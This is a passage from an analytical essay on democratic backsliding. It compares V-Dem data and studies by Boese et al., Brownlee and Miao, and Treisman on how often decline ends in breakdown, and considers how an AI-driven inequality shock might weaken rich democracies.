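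Democracy was declining in 44 countries, including the United States, Britain and seven members of the European Union. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years. V-Dem's score for Congress's power to restrain the president fell by a third in 2025 alone, though the ratings for elections stayed stable. The country's overall score of 0.57 was its lowest since 1965, according to Pew Research Center.

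Every country in western Europe and North America was still a democracy, so the figures don't contradict Przeworski and Limongi's finding about breakdown. But they show that a rich democracy can lose a good deal of freedom and remain a democracy. In the chain calculation, w might be a few per cent if "worse" means the end of democracy, and several times higher if it means weaker courts and a more powerful president.

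Some researchers doubt the size of the decline. *Global Challenges to Democracy* describes Andrew Little and Anne Meng's objection that V-Dem's experts may rate countries more harshly than they used to. Objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, avoid this problem but can miss pressure on judges or journalists.

Researchers also disagree about how often a decline ends in breakdown. *How democracies prevail* (Boese et al., 2021) examines both whether a democracy starts to decline and whether that decline ends in breakdown. Between 1900 and 2019, democracies began a substantial decline 96 times in 4,374 years of observation, or about 2 per cent a year. Of the 84 declines that had ended, 65 (77 per cent) ended in breakdown. Richer countries were less likely to start declining, but once a decline had begun, income no longer made a clear difference. Strong courts helped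 at both stages.

Brownlee and Miao's count for 2000 to 2019 looks much more hopeful, with 22 of 30 backsliding countries avoiding breakdown. Much of the gap comes from how the two studies classify sudden collapses. Boese and colleagues include Mali's 2012 coup among the declines that ended in breakdown, while Brownlee and Miao put breakdowns without earlier backsliding in a separate group of 20.

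The two teams also disagree about Hungary, which Brownlee and Miao count as a surviving democracy. In *The Danger Is Real*, Mounk (2022) called that judgement premature for both Hungary and the United States. Viktor Orbán's election defeat in 2026 partly supports Brownlee and Miao, though the opposition needed a landslide to win.

The 77 per cent figure does not apply directly to the United States, because the 84 cases include many young democracies and military coups. The finding about income is also an average over more than a century. But anyone reassured by American wealth should take that finding seriously, because V-Dem's data suggest that the United States has already entered the second stage.

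### When the shock is inequality

An AI-driven inequality shock might weaken the protection that high income gives a democracy. Przeworski and Limongi's explanation assumes that people in a rich country have enough to make a fight for power unattractive, but a high average income doesn't show this if most of the income goes to a small group of owners. Such an economy might behave more like the oil states, which both Przeworski and Limongi's study and Brownlee and Miao's treat separately. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel 2026) applies the earlier argument about lost leverage to the survival of democracies.

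Studies disagree on whether inequality itself endangers democracies. Treisman found no link between inequality before taxes and democratic breakdown. More unequal democracies failed slightly less often, though that could be chance. AFT's *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an article based on a study of democratic erosion this century, reaches the opposite conclusion. It lists 22 countries where democracy has eroded, including the United States, Brazil and Poland.

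Both results may be right. Treisman studied complete breakdowns over a long period, while the other study covered gradual erosion, which has become the more common danger in rich countries. Rising inequality therefore gives a forecaster more reason to raise the estimated risk of weaker courts and fewer freedoms than the estimated risk of dictatorship.
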